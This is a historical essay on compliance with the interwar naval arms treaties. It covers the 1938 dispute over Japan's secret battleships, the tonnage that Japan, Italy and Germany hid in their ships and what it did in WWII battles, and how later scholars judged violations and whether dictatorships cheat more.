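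### Japan's silence in 1938

Japan's new battleships got a much stronger response, although no foreign government could prove they existed. According to the State Department cable *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain prepared early in 1937 to tell Japan that the other naval powers had agreed to a 14-inch gun limit, hoping that Japan would treat the matter as more political than technical. Japan refused the limit. Another State Department cable reported that the foreign attachés in Tokyo expected at least one Japanese battleship of up to 50,000 tons.

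By January 1938 there were enough reports of oversized Japanese warships that London told Craigie, now its ambassador in Tokyo, to sound out the Japanese government (Evening Post, *Capital Ships*, 1938). A member of Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons, and Time magazine wrote of 46,000. On 7 February, Eden told the House of Commons that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized Japanese battleships and cruisers (Hansard).

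Two days earlier, the British, American and French ambassadors had delivered notes in Tokyo. The British note, quoted in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), asked for assurances by 20 February. If Japan did not reply, or replied without the information, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised ships above the limits.

Japan refused on 12 February, eight days before the deadline. It said that it had not signed the treaty and would discuss limits on size only together with limits on numbers. It also saw no logic in assuming that a country was building oversized ships just because it would not describe them (Press Association's *Details Refused*). A Japanese navy spokesman, Noda, made a better argument to the Evening Star (1938), that countries with fewer resources needed more secrecy because they depended more on special types of ship.

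Noda's argument has some force, since a weaker navy loses more when a rival can copy or counter its best design. But Japan's refusal to answer was still some evidence of cheating. Suppose a British minister thought it equally likely that Japan was or was not building oversized ships. Suppose also that Japan would always refuse to answer if it was building them, and would refuse half the time if it was not. After the refusal, he should have put the chance of oversized ships at two in three. A battleship took three years to build, so he could not wait until he was much more certain.

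### Acting without proof

The lack of proof was a bigger problem for the lawyers than for the admirals. Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, which covered oversized ships, let a government exceed the limits on size and guns only if a country outside the treaty had actually authorised, built or acquired such a ship. Article 26, which covered other changes in a country's security, had no such requirement, but it was usually read as only letting a government add ships to that year's programme.

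*Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records how this divided Washington. The navy wanted to invoke Article 25, and to act alone so that no outside agreement would limit how the United States provided for its defence. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, thought the United States could not certify that Japan had done any of the things the article listed. He also wanted to act with Britain, because the United States had practically invented this kind of treaty and should not be the first to break it up.

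Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, at first agreed with Davis about the evidence. On 8 March he wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull, 1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but that Japan's refusal to give information definitely affected American security. Within days he had given way on the choice of treaty article. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed that the three governments say the refusal left them "no alternative" but to accept the reports they had received, which shifted the burden of proof to Japan.

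France was less willing to raise the limit. At a meeting in London on 1 March, its representative, Cambon, said that his government had not been able to confirm that Japan was building such ships. France had good reason to ask for more proof, because a higher limit adopted in response to Japan would also let its neighbours Germany and Italy build larger ships.

Japan could still resolve the matter privately. Its ambassador in London had asked, apparently on his own initiative, what assurances would be enough. According to Johnson, the American chargé there, the Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan was not building and did not intend to build outside the limits, together with its maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and a warning if its plans changed. The figures could stay secret, and Japan could have similar information in return. Nothing came of the offer, although British officials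 told the Americans that they "knew" the ambassador had reported it to Tokyo. The quotation marks are in the cable and may hint at an intercepted telegram.

Britain saw no need to wait for an answer before giving notice under Article 25. The article required three months of consultation, so the powers could still drop the matter if Japan relented. Britain and the United States gave notice around 1 April. France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded it, and Japanese naval circles warned that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did (United Press Association's *Navy Strength*). By then the *Yamato* had been under construction for almost five months, and workers had just laid the keel of the *Musashi*.

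### Agreeing on 45,000 tons

The new limit was hard to settle. The Admiralty wanted about 42,000 tons, which it thought would make a well-balanced ship with nine 16-inch guns. It considered about 47,000 tons, with twelve guns, the next sensible size. The United States wanted no limit. The British figures come from a summary of American cables held by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents.

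Admiral Chatfield, the head of the British navy, argued on 12 April that even a high limit was better than none. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the delay embarrassed Britain, because its agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union obliged it to tell them exactly what it planned to build. The Admiralty had strongly wanted this exchange of information in 1935, but it was now putting pressure on Britain. The French delegate feared that without a ceiling the continental navies would start building larger ships, and might then do the same in smaller classes.

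On 3 May Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest limit the United States could accept, and agreed to keep the 16-inch gun. When the British tried again for less, Hull replied that they could have 45,000 or no agreement, and President Roosevelt approved the message. Britain meanwhile spent six weeks asking Tokyo for a sign that it would stay within 35,000 tons, and heard nothing (Auckland Star's *Britain's Reply* (1938)). The powers signed an agreement on 30 June, less than five months after the notes to Tokyo. Four days later a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would approach Japan once more. The minister said he saw no point, but hoped the Japanese government would notice the question (Hansard).

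This was fast for a diplomatic response, and it rested on a suspicion. But the new limit was far too small, at 18,000 tons below the real weight of the *Yamato*, and it only gave the powers permission to build. The United States did not lay the keel of its first ship to use the new limit, the *Iowa*, until June 1940. Britain began two ships of about 40,000 tons in 1939 and never finished them.

It was easier for governments to respond to Japan than to Italy. Japan had not signed the treaty, so nobody had to accuse it of breaking a promise, and the escalator clause provided a way to respond. Britain had measurements of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* but did nothing. The quality of the evidence seems to have mattered less than the stakes and whether the treaty offered a convenient response.

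### The ships the democracies did not build

All this concerned a few thousand tons here and there. Both democracies made much larger choices about the ships they were allowed to have.

| Date | Programme | What the treaties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1924 | United States authorises 8 heavy cruisers | Any number |
| February 1929 | United States authorises 15 cruisers and a carrier | Any number of cruisers until 1930 |
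| June 1933 | United States orders 32 ships with $238 million of public works money | More than this under the 1930 caps |
| March 1934 | United States authorises building up to the treaty limits | Full treaty strength at once |
| January to July 1937 | Britain begins 5 battleships | New battleships from 1 January 1937 |
| October 1937, June 1938 | United States begins 2 battleships | New battleships from 1 January 1937 |
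| May 1938 | United States authorises 20 percent more tonnage | No cap on totals |
| 1938 | Britain plans 2 battleships of up to 40,000 tons | 45,000 tons a ship from 30 June |

The American act of March 1934 authorised 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines to replace worn-out ships, on top of the 32 ships of the previous year. The United States was therefore about 135,000 tons short of the modern destroyers and submarines the treaties allowed it. The hidden excess in Japan's eight heavy cruisers was about 9,300 tons, or one fourteenth as much. This comparison slightly overstates the American shortfall, because the old destroyers still existed and had some fighting value.

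Nor did an authorisation put ships in the water. Under an older procedure that the U.S. Naval Institute (1938) describes, a proposal went through seven steps from the Navy Department to the president, and one bill both authorised the ship and paid for it. The 1934 act only authorised, and Congress had to find the money year by year. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, praised his government's firm defence of the ratios after the talks of 1934, but wanted it to reach them in fact as well as in principle. (His dispatch is on ibiblio, an online archive.)

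Japan's formal notice in December 1934 gave the United States two years' warning that the limits would end, but the United States did not begin its first new battleship until almost three years after the notice. A long warning is much less useful when the country that receives it does not act. Roosevelt asked for the 20 percent increase in January 1938, and Carl Vinson, the bill's sponsor, was already describing an $800 million programme the day before Japan refused to disclose its building plans. The increase was therefore not a response to the refusal, though the refusal probably made the bill easier to pass.

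### Did the treaties lull anyone?

Critics of arms control have long blamed the treaties for this slow start. Costlow argues that American restraint did not persuade Japan to restrain itself, and may have tempted it to race. He cites a study which found that expectations of further cuts made it awkward for the British Admiralty to ask for more aircraft carriers. He also quotes the historian John Maurer, who argues more narrowly that British and American leaders made "a serious strategic blunder" in the 1930s by trying to save the treaty system when they should have taken its collapse as the signal to rearm.

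Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at London in 1930, gave the opposite account in his memoirs, writing that Congress and the president, with public support, had prevented the building of warships. Michael Krepon, in *Naval Treaties* (2012), agrees with him and points out that American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942. None of the three writers is neutral. Stimson was defending his own treaty, Krepon co-founded a research centre named after Stimson, and Costlow came to the subject from the Pentagon's office for nuclear and missile defence policy.

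One test of the argument is what each navy did when a limit ended. Britain had clearly been waiting to build battleships. It laid down two on 1 January 1937, the first day it lawfully could, and three more by the end of July. It had also asked for relief from the 1930 limits on smaller ships before those limits expired. The treaties therefore restrained Britain in the mid-1930s. They probably were not the main restraint in the 1920s, because in 1919, more than two years before the Washington treaty, the government had told the armed forces to budget as if no great war would come for ten years.

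The United States, by contrast, could have built many more destroyers and submarines at any time and did not. Even after the treaty ban on Pacific bases had lapsed, Congress defeated a bill to improve Guam's defences because it did not want to provoke Japan (ibiblio's *Pearl Harbor Why, How, Fleet Salvage and Final Appraisal*). Congress probably would never have paid for the whole of Wilson's great fleet either, and without a treaty Japan might well have built a fleet more than 60 percent the size of the American one.

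Still, the treaties did affect American policy. The 1934 act capped the fleet at the treaty limits, and that cap stayed in American law until May 1938, more than sixteen months after the limits had ended for every signatory. Burns and Urquidi add that the American public's attachment to naval reduction made rearming difficult even with no treaty in prospect. In the talks of 1935 and 1936, the American government had nothing to threaten Japan with. Stimson seems right about who kept the ships from being built before 1934, but Maurer's argument is stronger for the next four years.

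### Why violations went unanswered

Craigie's remark about the submarines is the most direct evidence that officials judged some excesses too small to matter. It is consistent with the square law, under which a moderate improvement in a few ships makes little difference. But it is a single remark about old submarines, and nobody in London had to make the same judgment about a whole battle line.

Governments valued information in itself. Hull treated its loss as an injury to American security, separate from anything Japan might be building. Britain kept its agreement with Germany, which lied to the Admiralty but continued to send notices. Japan's new battleships broke no treaty, but it refused to send any information about them, and the other powers raised their limit. The two cases also differed in other ways. Rumours put the Japanese ships 8,000 to 15,000 tons over the limit, and Britain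 did not know the extent of Germany's cheating.

Industrial weakness only partly explains why governments did not respond more strongly to cheating. They could have protested without building anything, and the United States had spare shipyard capacity. Britain was closer to its limits. In 1938 the Admiralty ordered armour plate from Czechoslovakia because British mills could not make enough. With five battleships already under construction, Britain could not easily have built a sixth in response to a proven German or Italian violation, which would have been a strong reason not to look for proof. While the treaties lasted, no other government knew enough about the weight of Japan's cruisers to decide whether to tolerate it.

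## What the battle record says about the extra tonnage

Several of the overweight ships fought in the war. Judging whether the illegal weight helped means asking what a ship of legal size would have lacked and whether the result depended on it. Only a few battles can be judged this way, and each outcome had many causes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Actions 1939-41* (1942) found that the stronger force generally won, and that when it lost, surprise or chance was almost always involved. It is hard to isolate the effect of a few thousand tons in one ship from these results. A list of battles also can't show which attacks a heavier ship discouraged.

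The limits had also lapsed before the fighting began, so a Japanese cruiser that was legal in 1936 could lawfully have gained guns and torpedo tubes by 1941. But a dockyard can't easily replace a hull or its main armour, so the weight the builders put in at the start matters most here.

### The *Bismarck* and the *Hood*

The designers of Britain's *King George V* class gave up guns as they tried to stay near 35,000 tons. Naval Gazing's *The King George V class* explains that they chose four-gun turrets because three of them weighed 1,200 tons less than four three-gun turrets. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, a version with twelve 14-inch guns was still 450 tons too heavy in March 1936, and the finished ships carried ten.

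Germany had rejected similar economies. To reach 35,000 tons, the *Bismarck* would have had to lose more than 8,000 tons. All its guns and their equipment weighed less than 5,000 tons, so most of the saving would have had to come from thinner armour or a smaller hull. But it could have kept all eight of its 15-inch guns. The French *Richelieu* carried eight on about 37,250 tons by mounting them in two turrets, though this meant that one hit or breakdown could disable half of them.

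On 24 May 1941 the *Bismarck* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* met the *Hood* and the new battleship *Prince of Wales* in the Denmark Strait, between Iceland and Greenland. Within minutes the *Hood*'s magazines caught fire and the ship broke in two. Only three of its crew of more than 1,400 survived, according to Pope's *The Sinking of The Bismarck* (2018). The Royal Navy's *80th anniversary of the loss of the 'mighty Hood'* (2021) calls the news the service's greatest shock of the war. NavWeaps attributes the loss to the *Bismarck*'s third salvo, fired at about 16,500 yards, while the Battleship Bismarck Website attributes it to the fifth, at about 18,200.

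A legal ship with the same guns could have fired that salvo. The *Hood*, which the treaties allowed, was also nearly as heavy as the *Bismarck*, at 41,200 tons to 43,280. But its designers, working during the First World War, had given it a weak armoured deck. An American officer who had been aboard in late 1940 thought its gun-aiming equipment was no better than what he had used on an American battleship in 1927. Its admiral also steered almost straight at the Germans, so its rear turrets could not fire.

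The *Bismarck*'s extra armour made little difference that morning either. The *Prince of Wales* hit it three times. One shell wrecked a boat, one passed under the main armour belt and burst against an inner wall, and one went through the bow, where the plating was only 60 millimetres thick. The bow hit cut off more than 1,000 tons of fuel, and with British cruisers following by radar, Admiral Lütjens gave up his raid on Atlantic shipping and headed for France. The *Prince of Wales* ended the *Bismarck*'s mission even though it weighed over 5,000 tons less, had left its builders only seven weeks before, and had complicated turrets that kept failing.

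Luck mattered a lot in the next two days. British officers plotted radio bearings on the wrong kind of chart, so their ships steamed away from the *Bismarck* for seven hours. On 26 May torpedo bombers from the carrier *Ark Royal* attacked a British cruiser by mistake. Their torpedoes exploded harmlessly in the sea, so the crews changed the detonators before they flew again. Fifteen biplanes then attacked the *Bismarck*, and one torpedo jammed its rudders. NavWeaps calls rudders an unavoidable weak point in any warship, though the *Bismarck*'s badly designed stern made the damage worse.

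The thick armour finally came under heavy fire on 27 May. British ships fired 2,876 shells, of which perhaps 300 to 400 hit. Few reached the engines, and the hull stayed afloat for almost two hours, until the crew's scuttling charges hastened its sinking. But all the main turrets were out of action after about 45 minutes. Raeder had said the navy added weight to make its battleships hard to sink, and it succeeded. But by the US Naval War College's measure, a ship that is afloat but has no working guns has no fighting strength.

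### Italian cruisers at Cape Matapan

Two months earlier, British warships had destroyed three of Italy's four *Zara*-class cruisers in one night. On 28 March 1941 a British aircraft torpedoed the *Pola* south-west of Greece and left it unable to move. The Italian admiral sent its sister ships *Zara* and *Fiume* back to help, unaware that three British battleships were close by. Time's *Battle of Lonian Sea*, which still gave the *Fiume*'s weight as 10,000 tons, reported that a destroyer's searchlight caught the ship and that every shell of the *Warspite*'s first 15-inch broadside hit it.

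Regia Marina puts the Italian dead at more than 2,300, with another 800 taken prisoner. Those numbers fit the Naval Historical Society of Australia's figure of over 3,000 men lost.

These cruisers were 13 to 17 percent over the limit, and much of the excess was armour. Their 150-millimetre belt could resist another heavy cruiser's shells at ordinary ranges, but the *Warspite* fired 15-inch shells, about seven times as heavy, from less than 4,000 yards. The extra armour may have kept them afloat a few minutes longer, but a legal cruiser with a thinner belt would have sunk too.

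The Past's *Cape Matapan 27-29 March 1941* names the lack of radar as one of the Italian fleet's main handicaps. The lack of radar was probably not the only reason for the disaster, since the Italian navy had not prepared its heavy guns for use at night. Regia Marina's *Italian Night Surface Actions* gives reason for caution about blaming defeats on radar. Italians blamed an earlier night defeat on the radar of the British cruiser *Ajax*, but that set was designed to detect aircraft, and Italian gunfire disabled it during the action.

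Extra tonnage may have helped one Italian ship, the battleship *Vittorio Veneto*. An aircraft also torpedoed it that afternoon, and the ship took in thousands of tons of water but got home. At the legal weight it would have been at least 5,400 tons lighter, and the same flooding might have slowed it enough for the British to catch it. But its builders might equally have saved the weight on guns or armour and kept the same resistance to flooding.

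### Torpedoes at night

The case that illegal weight helped is stronger for the Japanese cruisers. On 27 February 1942 the *Nachi* and the *Haguro*, both of the *Myoko* class, led the force that met a mixed Dutch, British, American and Australian squadron in the Java Sea. They fired well over a thousand 8-inch shells and scored only a handful of hits, though one crippled the British cruiser *Exeter*. After dark their torpedoes sank two Dutch cruisers, including the Allied admiral's flagship, and ended his chance of stopping the invasion of Java.

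Torpedoes won this battle, and the ones the Naval General Staff had insisted on made up part of these ships' illegal weight. But Japan could have carried torpedoes without cheating. British heavy cruisers of about 10,000 tons had them, with eight 8-inch guns instead of the *Nachi*'s ten. Japan could also have added them after 1936, when no treaty limited its refits. Judging by this battle, the *Nachi* would have lost very little by carrying two fewer guns.

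In the early hours of 9 August 1942 a Japanese squadron surprised Allied cruisers off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal. It sank three American heavy cruisers and an Australian one, killed about a thousand men and lost no ship in the battle. Japanese lookouts, with excellent large binoculars, saw the Allied ships first, and the crews had practised this kind of attack for years. Of the five Japanese heavy cruisers there, only the *Chokai*, of the *Takao* class, exceeded 10,000 tons, and the other four were older.

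At the battle of Tassafaronga, on the night of 30 November, eight Japanese destroyers fought five American cruisers and their escorts. Japan had no cruisers in the fight, so the battle comes close to an experiment with its heavy cruisers removed. Japanese torpedoes sank one American heavy cruiser and badly damaged three others, while Japan lost one destroyer.

Two weeks earlier, the *Takao* and its sister ship *Atago* had relied more on gunfire. With the battleship *Kirishima*, they lit up the American battleship *South Dakota* with searchlights at 5,800 yards. About 27 shells hit the *South Dakota*, but NavWeaps reports that very few struck below the main deck. The ship survived, and another American battleship, the *Washington*, sank the *Kirishima*.

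### The *Mogami* and the *Mikuma*

Two *Mogami*-class cruisers carried the same extra weight at Midway in June 1942 but had very different fates. All four ships of the class were on their way to shell the island when Japan called off the operation. According to Pacific Eagles' *The Battle of Midway*, the order went to the wrong division and reached them hours late, when they were about 90 miles from the island. As they turned for home, a lookout saw an American submarine. The *Mikuma* turned 90 degrees instead of the 45 its admiral had ordered, and the *Mogami* ran into it.

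The collision crushed the *Mogami*'s bow and cut its speed to 12 knots. According to Lippman, writing for Warfare History Network, the damage control officer had the ship's torpedoes thrown overboard, which annoyed the captain. On 6 June American dive bombers found both ships. According to Military Wiki's *Japanese cruiser Mogami (1934)*, at least five bombs hit the *Mikuma*, whose torpedoes then caught fire and blew it apart. The *Mogami* took six hits and lost 81 men, but it reached port.

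A comparison of two ships can't prove much, because bombs land in different places. Still, it supports Hiraga's old worry that torpedoes were as dangerous to the ship carrying them as to the enemy. The weight Japan added after the typhoon may have helped the *Mogami* survive without its bow, since the original hull had buckled in a slight sea. If so, that part of the excess tonnage mostly made up for a weakness that overloading had caused.

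Aircraft crippled the *Bismarck* and the *Pola* and sank the *Mikuma*. The treaties limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but not the number or performance of the planes on them. They also did not limit torpedo range, the quality of lookouts' binoculars or how long crews trained at night. In these battles, each of those mattered more than an extra 10 or 20 percent of displacement.

### The ships that Britain held back

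The best case that the cheating mattered comes from ships waiting for a battle. According to NavWeaps, the British navy accepted that no ship of the *King George V* class could beat the *Bismarck* or the *Tirpitz* alone, so it planned to use its capital ships in pairs. When the *Bismarck* left Norway in May 1941, Admiral Tovey sent the *Hood* and *Prince of Wales* to one of its two likely routes into the Atlantic, and covered the other with the *King George V*, the old battlecruiser *Repulse* and an aircraft carrier. He used four capital ships, but would have needed only two if a single British ship had been enough on each route. On that reckoning, roughly 8,000 illegal tons in a German battleship kept two British capital ships from being used elsewhere.

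Britain badly needed new battleships in the Far East. In the autumn of 1941 Churchill wanted to send a small, fast squadron to deter Japan, as the *Tirpitz* was deterring Britain. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Disaster in the Pacific*, Admiral Pound, the head of the navy, objected that he could spare none of the new battleships unless the United States supplied modern ships able to fight the *Tirpitz*. Churchill prevailed. The International Churchill Society (2010) quotes him assuring Stalin that the *Prince of Wales* "can catch and kill any Japanese ship", but Japanese aircraft sank it on 10 December.

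In January 1942 the *Tirpitz* moved to Norway, close to the route of British supply convoys to Russia. *Home Waters and the Arctic*, a chapter in Stephen Roskill's official history, describes how every convoy became a major fleet operation and ships that Britain urgently needed in the Indian Ocean had to stay at home. Churchill thought that sinking the *Tirpitz* would alter "the entire naval situation throughout the world". In March he telegraphed Roosevelt about the American ships the Home Fleet would need, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1942). The new American battleship *Washington* was serving with the British in June, when the American navy fought at Midway without any modern battleships.

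The *Tirpitz* did its greatest damage without firing a shot. On the evening of 4 July, Pound feared that it was about to attack convoy PQ 17 and ordered the merchant ships to scatter. The battleship was at anchor in a Norwegian fiord. It sailed the next morning but turned back that night before coming near the convoy. The convoy had lost three of its 36 merchant ships to air attack before the order, and aircraft and submarines sank 20 more after the ships scattered. The Allies lost 430 tanks and 210 aircraft with the convoy, far more than were lost in most tank battles of the time.

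The illegal part of the *Tirpitz*'s weight probably explains only a little of this. Pound's staff expected it to overwhelm four cruisers and the convoy's escort, but a battleship of 35,000 tons could have done the same. The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* were below 35,000 tons even at their true weight and had only 11-inch guns, yet while they lay at Brest, Britain had to send a battleship with each important convoy going south. In a report available on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Raeder claimed that the two ships' raid in early 1941 had influenced the war as far away as the Mediterranean and the South Atlantic.

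Britain would have wanted two ships against one even if the ships had been equally matched. An admiral who sends one battleship against its equal has about an even chance of losing it, while by the square law a pair has four times the strength of a single ship. The British ships were also weak partly because of their 14-inch guns. Britain had settled on that size before Japan's refusal brought back the 16-inch limit, and it had no time to redesign the ships.

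Hidden strength is a poor deterrent. If the Admiralty had fully believed the declared 35,000 tons, the extra weight could not have made it more cautious. It might have sent one ship where it needed two and lost that ship, to Germany's gain. By the time the *Bismarck* was ready for sea, the British already regarded it as very dangerous, so Germany got some of the deterrence and less of the surprise. The deterrent effect still lasted. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Research guide B9 Royal Navy HMS King George V* lists Scapa Flow, in Scotland, as that ship's main base until 1944.

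### What the shipyards did from 1942

Japan's hidden tonnage was very small compared with what American shipyards built during the war. The aircraft carrier *Essex*, of 27,100 tons, entered service on the last day of 1942, and sixteen more of its class followed before Japan surrendered. The excess in Japan's twelve treaty cruisers totaled about 20,000 tons, less than one of these carriers. Japan completed five large carriers in the same years, not counting converted liners and auxiliaries, and built one of the five on the hull of a third *Yamato*-class battleship.

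The United States built these ships in response to the war, not to punish cheating. The US Navy ordered the first eleven of the class in 1940, after Germany had defeated France. But their construction shows what a country with spare industrial capacity could do about a rival's extra tonnage once it decided to spend the money.

The new carriers did not fight until the end of August 1943, almost 21 months after Pearl Harbor. The fleet that stopped Japan at Midway consisted largely of ships that the United States had built or planned under the treaties. By then Japan had taken the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. The United States could lose battles for a year and a half and still win the war with ships it had not yet finished. The Dutch could not survive early defeats in this way, and their forces on Java surrendered less than two weeks after the battle of the Java Sea.

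## How comparative studies judge compliance

Japan, Italy and Germany misstated the weights of their ships. Yet in 1968 the historians Burns and Urquidi, who compared interwar agreements for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that the naval treaties "appear to have been honored by their signatories". Within twenty years, other American scholars used the same treaties as evidence that dictatorships cheat. The two groups disagreed about some facts, but more about which acts counted as violations and which treaties to compare.

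### The case for a clean record

Burns and Urquidi covered agreements ranging from the armistices of 1918 to the demilitarisation of the Åland Islands in the Baltic. They found the most serious breaches in the German and Turkish armistices, the Treaty of Versailles, and a 1936 protocol that restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships. They found few such breaches of agreements in which the parties had a common interest, and they counted the naval treaties among these agreements.

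Burns and Urquidi did consider some accusations. Prosecutors at Nuremberg had charged Germany with building too many submarines and oversized capital ships, and Americans had suspected Japan of fortifying its Pacific islands. Burns and Urquidi thought the evidence supported none of these accusations. They were probably right about the submarines, and about the islands in the 1920s. But document C-23, the German navy's own list of true and declared weights, contradicts their conclusion about the capital ships, and it had been public for two decades when they wrote.

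Part of Burns and Urquidi's verdict holds on a narrow legal reading, since the 1935 letters set no maximum weight for a battleship. The 1937 agreement did set one, but they left it out of their list of the basic naval agreements. They also noted, however, that the 1935 agreement provided for a continuing exchange of information. A government that sends false figures has not honoured that provision, whatever weight its ships were allowed.

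The Japanese and Italian ships are harder to explain away, because they broke numerical limits that both governments had freely accepted. Burns and Urquidi did not mention them among the accusations they reviewed, probably because diplomats did not know the ships' weights and so rarely complained about them. A historian who looks for violations in the diplomatic files will miss those that were successfully concealed.

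| Ships | Over a cap on total tonnage | Over a cap on a single ship | False weight declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's *Myoko*, *Takao* and *Mogami* cruisers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italy's *Littorio* battleships | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italy's *Zara* cruisers | No cap | Yes | Yes |
| Germany's *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck* classes | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Japan's *Yamato* | No cap | No cap | No duty to declare |

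A scholar who counts only breaches of total tonnage would find Germany compliant, but counting false declarations would make all four of its battleships violations. A fourth possible test is whether the breach was militarily significant, and under it even Japan's cruisers might count as compliant. Burns and Urquidi leaned towards this test when they argued that even the most heavily violated treaties had caused no sudden change in the balance of power.

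### Inspectors and imposed treaties

Burns and Urquidi's most surprising finding was that closer supervision did not go with better compliance. If anything, the treaties with the most elaborate inspection had the most violations. They attributed this to how the treaties had come about, not to the inspectors. Defeated countries evaded terms that the victors had imposed, while countries that had negotiated their terms mostly kept them.

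This is plausible, but their sample cannot separate the two influences, because the victors both imposed the Treaty of Versailles and sent inspectors to enforce it, while the naval powers negotiated their treaties and sent no inspectors. Testing whether inspection helps would require a negotiated treaty with strong inspection or an imposed one without it, and the interwar years offer no good example of either. The closest is the Lausanne agreement on the Turkish straits, where Turkey accepted a weak international commission that it would never have proposed. Burns and Urquidi found no proven violations there, but one mild case is weak evidence.

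Inspection also increases the number of violations that are discovered. Suppose two treaties are each violated 20 times, and inspectors discover 16 of the violations under the first while attachés discover 2 under the second. The inspected treaty will appear to have been violated eight times as often, although the parties to both cheated equally. Violations of the naval treaties were probably undercounted in a similar way. Foreign officers properly measured one suspect cruiser, the *Gorizia*, and found it well over the limit.

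The timing of Germany's evasions gives slightly better evidence, because the comparison is within one country. Allied inspectors were in Germany until the mid-1920s, and its breaches in those years were mostly small. The overweight ships and the stored submarine parts came later, which is consistent with inspection having restrained Germany. But Allied troops also left the Rhineland in 1930, Hitler took power in 1933, and Germany was growing stronger throughout, so inspection can explain only part of the earlier restraint.

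The finding about supervision was politically convenient in 1968. The United States was preparing for strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, which would not admit inspectors, and the agency that funded the study existed to promote arms control. Still, Burns and Urquidi were careful scholars, and they warned that the interwar pacts could "provide historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument".

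### Do dictatorships cheat more?

By the 1980s the main dispute in American arms control was over Soviet cheating. From January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress formal reports of Soviet violations. The best-known violation was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that it broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

In 1987, in the middle of this dispute, Robin Ranger published a study of the naval treaties whose subtitle contrasted "Axis violations" with the "compliance policy failures" of the democracies. Charles Fairbanks and Abram Shulsky reviewed the history of arms limitation in the same year. Shulsky had worked on arms control policy at Reagan's Pentagon. All three found a pattern in which dictatorships violated agreements, while democracies kept them and failed to respond to the violations. They were right about many of the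 ships that Burns and Urquidi had missed.

Dodge (2026) makes the newest version of the argument in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. She holds that authoritarian states care less about compliance when a treaty restricts weapons they need for their political aims, and that democracies overlook violations because they have invested so much in the treaty. Her examples include the *Bismarck* and the heavy cruiser *Admiral Hipper*, whose true weight she puts at 14,475 tons. Much of her naval evidence comes from a 1984 book on German rearmament by Barton Whaley, who argued that Allied inaction encouraged Germany to attempt bolder violations.

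Dodge's best evidence comes from Thomas Phillips, the Admiralty's director of plans, who had helped to negotiate the 1935 agreement. When questions arose about the *Bismarck*, Phillips wrote that Britain's main safeguard lay "in the good faith of the signatories". An official who has negotiated a treaty has a reason to believe in it. But Dodge also argues that naval violations are comparatively hard to conceal, which conflicts with her report that the Admiralty grasped the full truth only when the Soviet navy passed on an estimate, seventeen months after the *Bismarck* sank. Wishful thinking may explain why the Admiralty was slow to change its mind, but the false draught figure that Germany had supplied is enough to explain the original mistake.

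The dates also fit the theory poorly. Japan held its first election with votes for all adult men in 1928, the year it accepted the overweight *Nachi*, and elected parties still formed its cabinets. Germany was a democracy both when its navy opened the submarine design office in the Netherlands and when it began its first armoured ship. Of the three cheats, only Italy was a dictatorship from its first overweight treaty ship to its last.

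The Japanese and German navies of the 1920s both had a good deal of freedom from civilian control. In Japan the Naval General Staff answered to the emperor, not the cabinet. In Germany a Berlin newspaper discovered in 1927 that the navy had been running a secret rearmament fund, and the defence minister resigned within months. This suggests a weaker form of the theory that seems more likely to be true, in which armed forces may cheat under any kind of government but a free press makes the cheating harder to hide. Even so, the scandal did not stop the German programme.

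Dictatorships also kept some agreements. Burns and Urquidi found no violation of the 1931 promise between Turkey and the Soviet Union, both one-party states, to announce new warships, though this was easy to keep because it didn't limit either fleet. The United States, a democracy, abandoned the submarine protocol on the first day of its war with Japan. There are plenty of violations by hostile dictatorships, but showing that these states cheat more often also requires counting the agreements they kept and the ones that democracies broke.

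*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) also studied enforcement, and Dodge cites it on Germany's long list of interwar violations. The two works are not independent, because the same institute published both, Koch reviewed Dodge's draft, and Keith Payne reviewed the 2018 study and wrote the foreword to Dodge's.

Dodge does agree with Burns and Urquidi that politics mattered more than verification. She points out that Britain and France had almost unlimited access to Germany in the first years after Versailles and still did not enforce the treaty. According to a 2015 Hoover Institution essay, the victors could see that Germany was deceiving the inspectors but did not force it to comply. Burns and Urquidi thought compliance depended on whether a country had bargained for the terms, while Dodge thinks it depends on the country's kind of government.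 Japan's cruisers count against both explanations, since Japan had negotiated its limits and was not yet a dictatorship when it first exceeded them.

### Judging the treaties by something else

In his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), the historian Ernest May traced how the lessons people drew from the conference changed from decade to decade. Commentators in the 1920s praised its boldness. By the late 1930s they were citing it as an example of wishful thinking, and in the early Cold War sceptics used it to demand strict enforcement of any controls on nuclear weapons. When the superpowers began to limit missiles, the political scientist Hedley Bull used it to warn that a cap on one weapon encourages work on others, as the battleship limits had encouraged work on carriers and submarines. As the Soviet threat faded, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval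 Arms Control Wins* (July 1991) presented the naval treaties as an instructive example of mutual benefit.

May's history is a reason to check each verdict against the ships, but it does not show that any verdict is wrong, because a convenient lesson can still be true. It also helps explain why several later scholars stopped treating compliance as the main question.

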